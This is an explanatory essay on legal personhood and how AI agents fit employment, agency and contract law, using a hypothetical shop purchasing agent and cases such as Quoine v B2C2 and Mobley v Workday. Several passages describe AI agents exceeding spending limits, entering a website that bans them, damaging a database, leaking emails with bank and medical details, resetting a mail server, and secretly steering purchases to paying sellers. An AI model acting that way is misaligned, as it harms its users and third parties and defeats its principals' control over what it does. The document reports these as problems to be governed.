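# Legal and Institutional Categories of Personhood, and Where AI Agents Fall

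## What is a legal person, and what is an AI agent?

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and owe duties in its own name. Human beings, companies, universities and states are all legal persons. Most legal questions start from this status, because a court has to know who the legal person is before it can ask whether that person broke a contract or owes compensation.

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to choose and take actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. Firms and consumers now use AI agents to buy goods, book travel, publish text and log in to other people's computer systems. Law, finance and computer security each sort the parties to such activities into categories (employee, company, customer, user, machine account and so on), and the category determines who may act, who is bound by an agreement and who pays when something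 goes wrong. AI agents fit none of these categories neatly. They are not legal persons in the United States or the European Union. Chesterman (2026) argues in *From Slaves to Synths* that most legal systems could make them legal persons, but none has to.

### What a legal person can do

Lawyers usually recognise a legal person by a few features. It can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. It also owes duties, and must pay or face some other sanction when it breaks them. A competent adult has all of these features, which makes it easy to think of personhood as all-or-nothing.

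In *Legal Personhood* (2023), the legal philosopher Visa Kurki calls the traditional definition of a legal person the Orthodox View and distinguishes several versions of it. In the loosest, anything that holds at least one legal right or bears at least one legal duty is a legal person. A stricter version requires both rights and duties. Another, common in continental Europe, requires only the capacity to hold rights.

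These definitions conflict with cases that lawyers regard as settled. In 2014 a New York appeals court applied the stricter definition when it refused to treat a chimpanzee as a person because chimpanzees cannot bear duties. Newborn babies cannot bear duties either, yet they are plainly legal persons. The loosest definition is too broad. Animal welfare statutes arguably give a cow a right against cruelty, at least if a right is an interest that somebody else's duty protects, but Western legal systems do not class cows as legal persons. American slave law before the Civil War is even harder to fit into these definitions, because it made enslaved people property but also let the state prosecute them for crimes and let them appeal their convictions.

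Kurki instead proposes the bundle theory, which treats legal personhood as a collection of separate rights and duties, called incidents. Something is a legal person when it holds enough of these incidents, but it need not hold them all. Passive incidents, which require no action by the holder, include protection of life and bodily integrity, protection from being owned, the capacity to own property, and standing, which means that a court will hear a claim in the holder's name. Active incidents include the power to make contracts and manage property without a representative, and responsibility for one's own crimes and torts (a tort is a civil wrong, such as carelessly injuring someone). A baby has only passive incidents. It can inherit a house, and a parent can sue in its name if somebody injures it, but it cannot sell the house and does not have to pay for what it breaks.

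A legislature can therefore grant these abilities separately. It could let an AI agent hold money and pay damages without protecting it from deletion, or impose duties on it without letting it own anything. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, starts from a position close to Kurki's and puts more weight on this flexibility. It proposes that societies assemble a different bundle of rights and duties for each problem, so that courts might, for instance, be able to sanction an AI agent that has no vote.

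In *Shaving Ockham*, a review of Kurki's earlier book on the same theory, Fasel doubts that the theory needs to be so complicated and proposes a simpler test, under which a legal person is whatever holds fundamental rights. These are robust protections of basic interests that the holder or a representative can enforce in court. The test sorts babies, cows, enslaved people and companies as lawyers already do. But Fasel is writing about animal rights, where the dispute is mostly over protection, and a test based on basic interests gives little help with AI agents, where the disputes are mostly over contracts and damages. Kurki's list is more useful here because it includes contracting and responsibility as separate items, though it is vague about how much of the bundle an entity needs to count as a person.

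### Natural and juristic persons

A natural person is a human being whom the law recognizes as a legal person. Humans now gain this status at birth, but the law has withheld it in the past. It denied the status to enslaved people for most purposes, and in part to married women in England, whose legal identity the common law largely merged into their husbands'.

A juristic person is a legal person that is not a human being. A legislature or court must decide to create this status, usually for practical reasons. The Supreme Court of India (2019), in a judgment on who owned a disputed religious site at Ayodhya, traced such decisions to historical circumstance, necessity and convenience. It observed that the ultimate beneficiaries are always natural persons, and added that juristic personality "does not automatically grant an ensemble of legal rights". A juristic person has only the rights that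 the reason for creating it requires. The court reached this view, which is close to the bundle theory, by looking at what earlier judges had done. Four examples show how much the bundles differ.

The company is the most familiar example. Its founders create it by filing forms and paying a fee, and it then owns assets and signs contracts through its directors, officers and employees. In some countries, one founder can be enough. In Kurki's example, a vet called Mary sets up Mary Inc. and can then sign either as herself or as the company, each of which has its own assets and debts. An owner like Mary usually has limited liability, meaning she loses no more than she put in if the company cannot pay its debts.

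A Hindu idol can own property under Indian law. Rulers and worshippers had given land to temples for centuries, and courts in British India had to decide who owned it. They chose the idol, as the embodiment of the religious purpose behind the gift. A manager called a shebait looks after the property and sues on the idol's behalf. If the shebait is negligent or hostile, another person with an interest in the endowment may sue, according to International Business Times's report on the Ayodhya judgment. The court awarded the Ayodhya site to the deity, Shri Ram Virajman, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Ayodhya Title Dispute*.

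The New Zealand Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person with the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*. An office called Te Pou Tupua acts in the river's name and takes responsibility for its liabilities. Two people hold the office, one nominated by the Māori tribes with interests in the river and the other by a government minister. Neither is personally liable for what they do in good faith in that role.

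A ship can be the defendant in a lawsuit. In an action in rem (Latin for "against a thing"), the claimant has the ship arrested, and the court can order its sale if no owner appears to defend it and satisfy the claim. Chambers' *Shipping 2025* (2025) explains that under US law, a supplier generally has a claim against the ship itself when the owner, or someone with the owner's authority, orders its supplies. In 1981, a US federal appeals court heard a leasing company's claim against a barge named ARLINGTON, and Judge Brown upheld the old practice of seizing a vessel before any hearing.

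Lawyers disagree about whether the ship is a person. One theory treats it as a juristic entity that can itself commit wrongs. The rival theory treats arrest as just a procedure for bringing the owner to court and securing the debt. The bundle theory makes this dispute less pressing. A ship can answer a claim, and the claimant recovers from the ship's own value, but the ship has few of the other incidents on Kurki's list.

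A company, an idol or a river always acts through a human being in a known office. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, argues that non-human persons have worked this way for two thousand years, through officeholders whom the law can locate, question, prosecute and replace. Ships fit the pattern less well, because claimants sue the ship when its owner may be abroad or hidden behind other companies. But the court can still seize the ship, which is a large and valuable object in a harbour. An AI agent may have neither a human officeholder nor a comparable object for a court to seize.

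### What an AI agent is

The core of an AI agent is a model, a program that a firm has trained on large amounts of data to produce text or other output in response to an input. To make an agent, a developer surrounds the model with software that gives it a goal, passes its output to tools such as a web browser or a payment account, and feeds the results back so that the model can choose the next step. An agent given the goal of restocking a shop might check the inventory, compare prices on several sites, fill in an order form and pay, without a human looking at the steps in between.

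Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a 2026 US bill, makes roughly the same distinction. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the bill concerns programs that use an AI model to plan, act and use tools to complete a task, rather than answer a single prompt. Leibo and colleagues also distinguish the agent from its underlying model. They focus on agents that run for a long time, remember past interactions and adapt, because people can form lasting relations with them.

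The word "agent" causes some confusion because it has an older meaning in law. A legal agent is a person who acts for another person, called the principal, with the principal's consent and under the principal's control. An AI agent also acts on somebody's behalf, and it is convenient to call them its principal too. But sharing the word doesn't make an AI agent a legal agent, since it is not a person.

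AI agents are also hard to count. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that they have no bodies, that they can copy, split and merge, and that what looks like one agent is often several running copies based on more than one model. Indian judges faced a similar problem when they asked whether a god could be a legal person. They concluded that an omnipresent being has no boundary separating one legal subject from the next, and they attached personality to the purpose represented by the idol, which a court could identify. Any rule that gives AI agents rights or duties will need a comparable way to identify the agent it applies to.

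### The people behind an AI agent

An AI agent usually involves several parties. The developer trains the model or builds the agent, and different firms often do these two jobs. The deployer puts the agent to work, and the user gives it instructions. A third party is anyone else the agent deals with or harms. One party can fill more than one role. A shop that runs a purchasing agent for itself is both deployer and user, but when a bank offers an agent to its customers, the bank is the deployer and each customer is a user.

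Outsiders can see much more of the chain behind some agents than others. Rajagopalan distinguishes agents built and deployed by one firm, agents whose developer and deployer are different but known, and agents with no identifiable developer or deployer. As an example of how an agent could lose its owner, Leibo and colleagues describe a system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after the owner has died.

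Even when everyone involved is known, the user may not know whose interests the agent serves. The Regulatory Review describes a shopping agent whose developer has given it instructions, which the user never sees, to favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. Christina Lee, a law professor at the University of San Diego, calls developers with such hidden influence "shadow principals".

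When an agent causes harm, a court may first have to settle attribution, the legal step that treats an act as the act of a particular person. It also needs a ground for making somebody pay, and there are several:

- Fault liability falls on a person who has done wrong, most often through negligence, the failure to take reasonable care.
- Strict liability requires no proof of fault.
- Product liability makes the manufacturer or seller of a defective product answer for the harm that the defect causes, and it is often strict.
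- Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrong because of the relation between them, as an employer pays for an employee, without any fault of the payer's own.

Choosing among these grounds is difficult when the chain of causes is long. Chesterman notes that the problem might come from the programmer's code, the operator's oversight, the manufacturer's design or something the system learned by itself.

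### A purchasing agent that exceeds its limit

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to buy its stock and lets it spend up to 10,000 dollars per order. Another firm built the agent on a model that a third firm trained. The agent places a 60,000-dollar order, logs in to a website whose operator bans AI agents, and damages a supplier's database. Nobody at the shop approved any of these actions.

The shop here is the deployer, the user and the principal. The firm that built the agent and the firm that trained the model are both developers. The seller of the goods, the operator of the website and the supplier with the damaged database are third parties.

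The first issue is the order. The seller wants 60,000 dollars, and the shop says it never agreed to spend more than 10,000. Is the shop bound by the contract anyway, and does it matter whether the seller knew about the limit? If the shop is not bound, is anyone else?

Whether the login was lawful depends on whether the agent had permission. The shop wanted the agent to find and buy goods, but the website's operator had barred all AI agents. Could the shop give the agent permission that the operator had withheld? If the access was unlawful, was it made by the shop, one of the developers, or no one identifiable in law?

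Somebody also has to pay to repair the database. The shop chose the agent and set it to work. One developer wrote the software that connected the model to the shop's accounts, and the other trained the model that picked the actions. The supplier may not be able to show which of the three was careless, or that any of them was. Does the supplier have to prove fault at all? If one of the three has to pay, which one?

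## Is an AI agent an employee, a contractor or an agent in law?

If a human buyer had placed the shop's 60,000-dollar order, a court would first ask whether the buyer was the shop's employee, independent contractor or legal agent. These categories overlap, because an employee who deals with outsiders for an employer is also the employer's legal agent. Under the prevailing view in the United States, software cannot be any of the three, because each must be a legal person. But scholars borrow from the rules for these categories when they propose rules for AI agents. The company that supplies an AI agent can also be a contractor or a legal agent.

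Most of these rules are common law, which judges made case by case. The standard summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. It does not bind courts, but courts and legislatures widely treat it as authoritative (Cheong, Hua and colleagues, *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*).

### Employees and contractors

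Under the common-law test, as the Restatement puts it, an employee is a legal agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, the manner and means of the work. A driver is probably an employee if the firm has the right to decide which route to take and when to stop for lunch, even if it never does so, and probably a contractor if the firm only names the destination. Courts also consider who supplies the tools and the workplace, how much skill the work takes, whether the firm pays by the hour or by the job, how long the relationship lasts, and whether the worker runs a separate business, and no single factor is decisive.

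California makes it harder to call someone a contractor. Its Supreme Court adopted the ABC test in 2018 in *Dynamex*, a case about delivery drivers, and the legislature extended the test by statute the next year. A worker counts as an employee unless the hiring firm proves all of the following:

- (A) The worker is free from the firm's control and direction, both under the contract and in practice.
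- (B) The work falls outside the usual course of the firm's business.
- (C) The worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind.

A bakery that calls in a plumber can usually meet all of these conditions. If it regularly brings in cake decorators to finish its custom cakes, it fails (B). The legislature has exempted many occupations. The ABC test mainly determines who gets minimum wages, unemployment insurance and similar protections. The common-law test still determines whether the firm must pay for harm the worker does to an outsider.

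### Who pays for a worker's mistakes

An employer is vicariously liable for torts that an employee commits within the scope of employment. That scope includes assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control, but not an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve the employer at all. A delivery driver who runs a red light on the way to a customer is still acting within that scope.

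Courts sometimes interpret the scope of employment broadly. In *Bushey v. United States* (1968), a federal appeals court held the US government liable for a drunken sailor who, on the way back to a Coast Guard ship, opened valves on a dry dock and flooded it. The sailor was not doing anything useful for the Coast Guard, but the court reasoned that some damage by crew members coming and going was foreseeable.

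A firm is generally not liable for the torts of an independent contractor, who controls the work and can insure against its risks. One exception is negligent selection, where the firm is liable for its own carelessness in choosing the contractor. Another is the non-delegable duty, a duty of protection that a firm keeps even when someone else does the work. The Restatement applies this exception whether or not the delegate is a legal agent, so a firm with such a duty could hardly escape it by giving the task to software.

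In *Governing AI Agents*, the law professor Kolt (2026) sees a model for AI in a related rule that makes principals liable for carelessness in selecting, training, retaining or supervising a legal agent. A comparable rule could cover the firms that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. But the rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits systems whose behaviour is so hard to predict.

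### How legal agency works

Legal agency requires the consent of both the principal and the agent, but neither has to sign anything. Under the Restatement, calling a relationship "agency" in a contract or in ordinary business usage does not make it agency in law.

A legal agent can bind the principal within the limits of its authority. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has said and done. It includes implied authority to fill in details. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes an assistant who must get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a 150-dollar courier, although others charge 100 and 75. Since the boss stressed the urgency and gave no budget, the assistant probably had authority to choose the expensive one. *AI Agents and the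 Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) adds a 100-dollar limit to the example. An assistant who spends 150 dollars has then exceeded that authority and would have to cover the extra 50.

Apparent authority protects third parties who cannot see the principal's private instructions. It exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority and that belief comes from the principal's own conduct. If a company gives someone the title of purchasing manager and pays for whatever that person orders, a seller may rely on the next order. The order binds the company even if it exceeds a secret spending limit, unless the seller knew or should have known about the limit.

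A principal can also approve an unauthorized act afterwards. This is called ratification, and it gives the act the same effect as if the agent had been authorized from the start. The principal must know the important facts, but can approve through conduct, such as keeping and reselling goods the agent bought without authority.

In return for this power, a legal agent owes fiduciary duties, which require putting the principal's interests first. The agent may not make secret profits. For example, if an agent is sent to buy 100 widgets for 10,000 dollars and finds them for 9,000, the agent may not keep the difference. The agent must also act with ordinary competence, stay within the authority given, follow lawful instructions and report facts that the principal would want to know. An agent who breaches these duties may have to repay profits or compensate the principal. Agents can claim back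 expenses and legal costs if they have met their duties.

Third parties can sometimes bring a claim against the legal agent. Someone who makes a contract without revealing that they are acting for a principal becomes a party to it, because the other side was relying on them to perform. Someone who wrongly claims authority can owe damages to the person misled. These rules give human agents a financial reason to be open about whom they act for and how far their authority goes.

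### Why a computer program is not a legal agent

Under section 1.04 of the Restatement, only a legal person can be a principal or a legal agent. Comment e excludes computer programs: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them."

The first two words of that sentence allow for change. Kolt points out that the comment cites only one article in support and omits earlier scholarship that takes the opposing view. The comment also reflects how people saw the technology at the time. In 2006, Deborah DeMott, the law professor responsible for drafting the Restatement, compared electronic agents to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. Kolt considers such descriptions out of date now that AI systems can strategically withhold information and deceive people.

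Some scholars would go further and treat AI agents as legal agents. Matthew Scherer, whom Kolt quotes, argues that agency law already deals with intelligent agents who use discretion and sometimes do the opposite of what they were told, so an AI agent that disobeys is a familiar problem. Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggest that the case for applying agency law grows with the autonomy of the software.

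Chesterman drew the opposite conclusion in an earlier book. A principal is generally not liable for acts beyond a legal agent's actual or apparent authority, so agency law helps least when an AI agent has escaped its user's control. The philosopher Matthew Oliver adds that liability for a legal agent's torts depends partly on how much control the principal has, so operators could reduce their liability by controlling their software less.

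This is a serious problem for the proposal. When a human agent exceeds their authority, the law can excuse the principal because the agent remains liable. If courts gave AI agents the same status without giving them any money, the user would gain a defence and the injured party would have nobody to sue in the user's place.

### Agency law as a guide to design

Kolt uses agency law as a list of things that tend to go wrong when one party acts for another, and so do Desai and Riedl. None of them asks courts to treat AI agents as legal agents.

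Kolt gives the example of an AI agent told to make a million dollars on a retail website from an investment of 100,000. The instruction does not specify which site to use, what to sell, how to advertise or when to check back with the user. A human agent would have to fill these gaps by reasonably interpreting what the principal wants. Kolt thinks AI agents need similar rules of interpretation, perhaps combined with training that makes them unsure of the user's goals and so more likely to ask. A human agent can normally appoint a subagent only when the principal seems to consent or in an emergency, but some AI agents already create others to share the work.

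But Kolt does not think the usual ways of disciplining human agents will work on AI agents. Bonuses and fines do not influence software that has no use for money. Programming an AI agent to value its own money would create the conflict of interest that the duty of loyalty exists to prevent. People struggle to supervise an AI agent that acts so quickly and so often, and checking every step defeats the purpose of delegating. Kolt would therefore place liability on the people and firms involved, according to how well each could have prevented the harm and how able each is to pay for it.

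Desai and Riedl are more optimistic, because software also allows controls that do not exist for people. An employee who is told to report every purchase can lie, but a programmer can build the reporting into an AI agent, leaving it little room to disobey. An AI agent also needs the seller's cooperation to buy anything online, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program make requests of another. Whoever runs the interface can refuse a request. In the purchasing example, the shop could have its payment system reject any order above 10,000 dollars, instead of relying on the AI agent to observe the limit.

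Desai and Riedl also criticize Kolt for calling monitoring ineffective and then recommending monitoring tools. Kolt claims that human monitoring is insufficient by itself, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Their approach works best for limits that a program can check, such as a price or a list of approved sellers.

Loyalty is harder to check. Riedl and Desai give the example of a shopping agent that secretly favours certain sellers. A user sets a limit of 500 dollars, and the AI agent finds the item for 425 dollars but buys it for 450 from a seller that has a deal with the agent's platform. The purchase is still within the budget. They accept that computer science has neglected this problem, and they want developers to train models to be loyal to the user and to disclose the user's identity to sellers.

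### One agent and several rule-makers

The developer behind the 450-dollar purchase is what Lee calls a shadow principal, a party with hidden influence over the agent. Lee would adapt agency law to deal with this influence. Cheong and colleagues think adapting it would not be enough, because agency law assumes one principal and one agent, while several firms and the user all shape an AI agent's behaviour. No single party among them fits the role of legal agent, and the user has no contract with most of the firms.

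Researchers have gone through the fiduciary duties and reported failures in each. In a 2026 test of 23 language models by Wu and colleagues, most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents, and some of this behaviour came from instructions that users could not see. Shapira and colleagues (2026) documented AI agents that handed over 124 emails containing bank details and medical records after someone other than the owner called the request urgent. Another agent reset an entire mail server to delete one email. Even the cost of a task is hard to report in advance. Bai and colleagues (2026) found that the amount of text a model processed, which is what users pay for, could vary by up to 30 times between runs of the same coding task.

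This evidence shows that trusting AI agents is risky, but it does not show that agency law cannot apply to them. Human agents who take kickbacks or ignore instructions are still legal agents, and better models may remove many of the errors. Having several parties set the rules does not rule out agency either, since a lawyer acts for a client while following the rules of a court and a professional body. But the client can find out what those rules are, whereas the user of an AI agent usually cannot see the developer's instructions. This difference supports Lee's focus on hidden influence more than it supports abandoning agency law.

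Cheong and colleagues' argument about discipline is stronger, because it would hold even if AI agents performed better. An AI agent has no assets, income or liberty to lose, so the threat of liability cannot change its behaviour directly. It also cannot consent to the relationship, as Desai and Riedl agree. A legislature could provide the assets, but doing so would give the AI agent at least part of the bundle of rights and duties that makes up legal personhood.

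*Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of Cheong and colleagues' argument, gives the example of a fictional literary agency, LitAI, that uses AI agents to pitch new authors' books to publishers. The paper concludes that LitAI is the legal agent and should take full responsibility for what its software does. The software is hard to treat as LitAI's subagent, because a subagent is personally liable to the author and must put the author's interests above LitAI's. The software cannot pay damages, and LitAI's instructions generally override the author's.

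This does not work for every product. When an airline's AI agent books a flight for a customer, the software acts for the airline and the customer is a third party. If a chatbot only researches cheap flights for someone, there is no agency relationship, because nothing it does affects anyone else's legal position.

Treating a provider as a legal agent doesn't guarantee users much protection either. The provider can use its terms of service to narrow its duties, cap what it pays and send disputes to private arbitration. Legislatures have stopped some professions from doing this. California, for example, licenses talent agents and prohibits them from splitting fees with employers, but there is no similar law for most of the work AI agents do.

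### *Mobley v. Workday*

A federal court in California has considered whether a software company can be a legal agent when its program screens job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

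The federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the main claims against Workday to proceed on that basis, though Workday was not the employer. Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday the traditional hiring task of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. It made no difference that Workday did this with AI instead of human staff. The judge rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency.

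In May 2025 the judge let the age claims go forward as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate. In the first, the judge assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, and in the second, the judge considered only whether the applicants had enough in common to sue together.

The case fits the Restatement's position on software. The possible legal agent is Workday, a company that can make agreements and pay damages, and the program is its instrument. The ruling is a limited precedent for other AI agents, because the court was interpreting the word "agent" in discrimination statutes and the case concerns a task that employers had handed over to the vendor. A firm that only sells software for customers to run may not have taken on any of their tasks.

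### The labels applied to the purchasing agent

On the control factors, the shop's purchasing agent looks more like an employee than a contractor. The shop can give it detailed instructions, inspect its work and switch it off. It uses the shop's accounts, and buying stock is part of the shop's regular business. The ABC test would also suggest that it is an employee, since the shop could not prove any of the test's three conditions. But California's statute applies to a person who provides labour or services for pay, so a court would not reach those conditions.

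If a court treated the AI agent as an employee anyway, the damage to the supplier's database would probably fall within the scope of employment, because placing orders was the assigned work. The supplier would then not have to prove that the shop was careless, but it would still have to show that the "employee" committed a tort. A court can judge a human buyer against what a reasonably careful buyer would have done, but Cheong and colleagues observe that no comparable professional standard exists for AI agents.

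The supplier would be much worse off if the AI agent were treated as a contractor. The shop would usually owe nothing unless it had chosen the AI agent carelessly or had a non-delegable duty, and the AI agent would have no money or insurance to cover the loss.

Agency law might still bind the shop to the 60,000-dollar order, even though the AI agent's actual authority stopped at 10,000 dollars. If the shop had already paid for large orders placed by the same AI agent, the seller could argue apparent authority, unless it knew about the limit. If the shop discovered the order and sold the goods anyway, it would probably have ratified the contract. If these arguments failed, the seller could still sue a human agent for claiming authority they did not have, but it could not bring that claim against an AI agent.

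The firm that built the purchasing agent might be the shop's legal agent if it ran the service itself, chose the sellers and placed the orders on the shop's behalf. It would then owe the shop a duty of loyalty, subject to its terms of service, and could not secretly steer orders to sellers that paid it. If the firm only licensed the software for the shop to run, the case for calling it the shop's legal agent would be much weaker.

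Under the current Restatement, the AI agent is the shop's instrument. Whether the shop must pay for the order depends on how contract law treats orders placed through software. To recover for the damage to the database, the supplier needs a claim against the shop or the developers for their own carelessness, or against a manufacturer or seller for a defective product. Treating the AI agent as a tool therefore leaves the supplier with more to prove than if a careless employee had done the damage, even though it may sound as though it makes the user responsible for everything.

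## Who is bound when an AI agent makes a contract?

Contract law had to deal with contracts made through software long before AI agents existed. By the 1990s, companies' computers were sending each other orders that no employee read. Legislatures confirmed that the people and companies using such software could make binding contracts through it, but did not make the software a party to the contract or a legal agent.

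### Electronic agents in American statutes

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model statute that US states can enact. Every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Congress passed a federal counterpart, the E-SIGN Act, in 2000.

Both statutes use the term "electronic agent". The federal definition, in the U.S. Code, covers a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual at the time". UETA's definition is almost the same, and an AI agent that places orders fits it easily. Under UETA's official comments, an electronic agent is a tool, and the person who employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. It is not a legal agent, despite the name. The drafters had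 in mind software that could only follow preset instructions, but they foresaw programs that would learn from experience and expected courts to adapt the definition.

Section 14 of UETA allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, in the wording of the West Virginia Code's *Automated transaction* section. An electronic agent and a human can also form one. According to the comments, the intention to make a contract comes from the way people program and use the machine. The shop therefore cannot escape the 60,000-dollar order just because nobody there saw it. But ordinary contract law still governs the contract's terms and any defence to it.

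Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which includes the acts of the person's software. The comments give the example of a computer programmed to order goods when it receives inventory information "within particular parameters". They do not discuss a computer that goes outside its parameters, as the shop's AI agent did.

The E-SIGN Act also leaves open who is bound when an AI agent makes a contract. It prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, but only if the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that this condition leaves courts room to decide when attribution is appropriate.

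Section 10 of UETA also covers errors. Suppose a customer types 1,000 instead of 100 on an automated website that offers no chance to correct the order. The customer can cancel by promptly reporting the error, returning the goods as instructed and taking no benefit from them. Sellers can prevent such cancellations by adding a confirmation page, but they cannot remove the customer's right by contract.

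This right covers only errors by an individual, meaning a human being. If a customer's AI agent enters the wrong quantity, this would count as a system error under the comments and usually fall under the general law of mistake. A shopper who mistypes an order therefore seems to have better protection than one whose AI agent makes the same error. A separate rule applies when the parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors in transmission. If only one party follows it, that party can avoid an erroneous record that the procedure would have caught.

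### The UN model law

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The Model Law has no legal force until a country enacts it. The text and its official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) cover software whose output can vary even when the input stays the same, so they apply to AI agents as well as to simpler programs.

Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. If a shop uses an AI agent to buy stock, the shop can still count as the person using it even when the agent runs on another firm's servers. A surprising result does not by itself defeat attribution.

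Article 8, which is optional, softens this rule. The other party cannot rely on an automated action if both of these conditions hold:

- The party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

Countries can leave out Article 8 because some drafters thought existing rules on mistake were sufficient. Even where it applies, the parties can agree on a different rule. The European Law Institute, a private body that drafts model rules, has a project on such agreements. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft that the institute has not yet approved.

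It is unclear whether any country has enacted the 2024 model law. More than 100 jurisdictions have adopted UNCITRAL's first model law on electronic commerce, from 1996, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. The Commonwealth's 2025 model law covers automated contracting and is meant to help member countries adopt the newer UNCITRAL texts. *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the European Commission was considering whether to bring the 2024 text into EU law or rely on recommendations and voluntary contract terms. The Commission expected an external study in 2026.

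### *Quoine v B2C2*

*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, is a leading judgment on mistakes in contracts between computer programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was its main market-maker, constantly posting offers to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. B2C2, a trading firm, was a smaller market-maker on the same exchange. Both companies used software that traded without human involvement.

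On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to its trading program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped posting new offers to trade ether for bitcoin. Over the next six days the existing offers dwindled. Quoine's exchange software calculated, from the few offers left, that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans. It automatically placed orders on their behalf to buy ether at the best available price.

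The best available price was B2C2's. Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who designed its software, had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the exchange had too few offers for the software to calculate a normal price. The fallback was about 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades B2C2 received roughly 3,090 bitcoin for 309 ether, which was worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in the exchange's user agreement that made completed orders irreversible.

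Quoine argued that the two customers had bought the ether by mistake. A mistake by only one side seldom undoes a contract. In Singapore, the contract is void if the mistake concerned a fundamental term and the other side actually knew about it. If the other side didn't know but should have, a court can still set the contract aside if that side behaved unconscionably. These rules were difficult to apply because nobody at B2C2 knew the trades were happening.

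The majority looked instead at what the programmer had known. Both sides' programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the judges could trace B2C2's offers to Boonen's choices. They asked whether Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. They would also have counted anything that he or anyone else running the program learned before the trades. Otherwise, a trader who noticed a fault on the other side could profit from it by leaving their own program on.

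B2C2 won on this point. The court accepted that Boonen had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in unexpected conditions. He had not foreseen the events that followed. The morning after the trades he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", but the email showed only what he knew by then. The majority also held that the customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract.

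Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what someone in Boonen's position would have thought if he had known what was happening. Mance believed any trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. He would therefore have let Quoine undo the trades, since no third party had yet relied on them. Computers, he wrote, are "outworkers, not overlords". The majority thought that people who choose to trade through programs give up the chance to review each deal, and that a court should not restore it afterwards.

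The majority's view makes most sense on an exchange, where a buyer may resell an asset within seconds. It is less convincing for a shop's order for stock that is still in the seller's warehouse when someone notices the problem.

### Why the programmer test is difficult to apply to a language model

The majority framed its test for deterministic programs, and it is hard to see how the test would work for an AI agent built on a language model. Boonen chose the number 10 and put it in the code, but nobody put a 60,000-dollar order into the shop's AI agent. The order depended on the model and tools supplied by the two developers, the shop's request for stock, and what the seller's website displayed that day. The same request might produce a different order next time.

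It is unclear whose knowledge a court should examine. The firm that trained the model knows most about how it works but nothing about the deal, while the shop knows what it wanted but may not know why the model chose that order. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

A court can still apply the part of the test that concerns what people learned while the program was running. If a seller's staff notice that a customer's AI agent is placing absurd orders and keep accepting them, the court can take that into account. But often nobody will be watching, so nobody will have the relevant knowledge, and the party that gained from the error would usually keep the benefit. An AI agent's logs might contain text identifying a price as a probable error, but neither *Quoine* nor the model law settles whether the company using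 the agent then "knows" about the error.

UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring a party's state of mind from the design of its system and the circumstances in which the party used it, but decided to leave the issue to judges. Mance's approach and Article 8 are easier to apply to AI agents, because a court can ask what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have realised, without having to find a programmer who chose the terms. However, companies would be less certain that an automated deal is final.

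### Does the shop have to pay 60,000 dollars?

There is little case law on contracts made by AI agents. Baker McKenzie found in 2026 that few US laws or court decisions mention AI agents. Hoppe (2026), in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, treated enforceability as a question that a court would eventually have to decide. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong information, but based the decision on negligence rather than contract law. The answers below therefore apply general contract law to the purchasing example.

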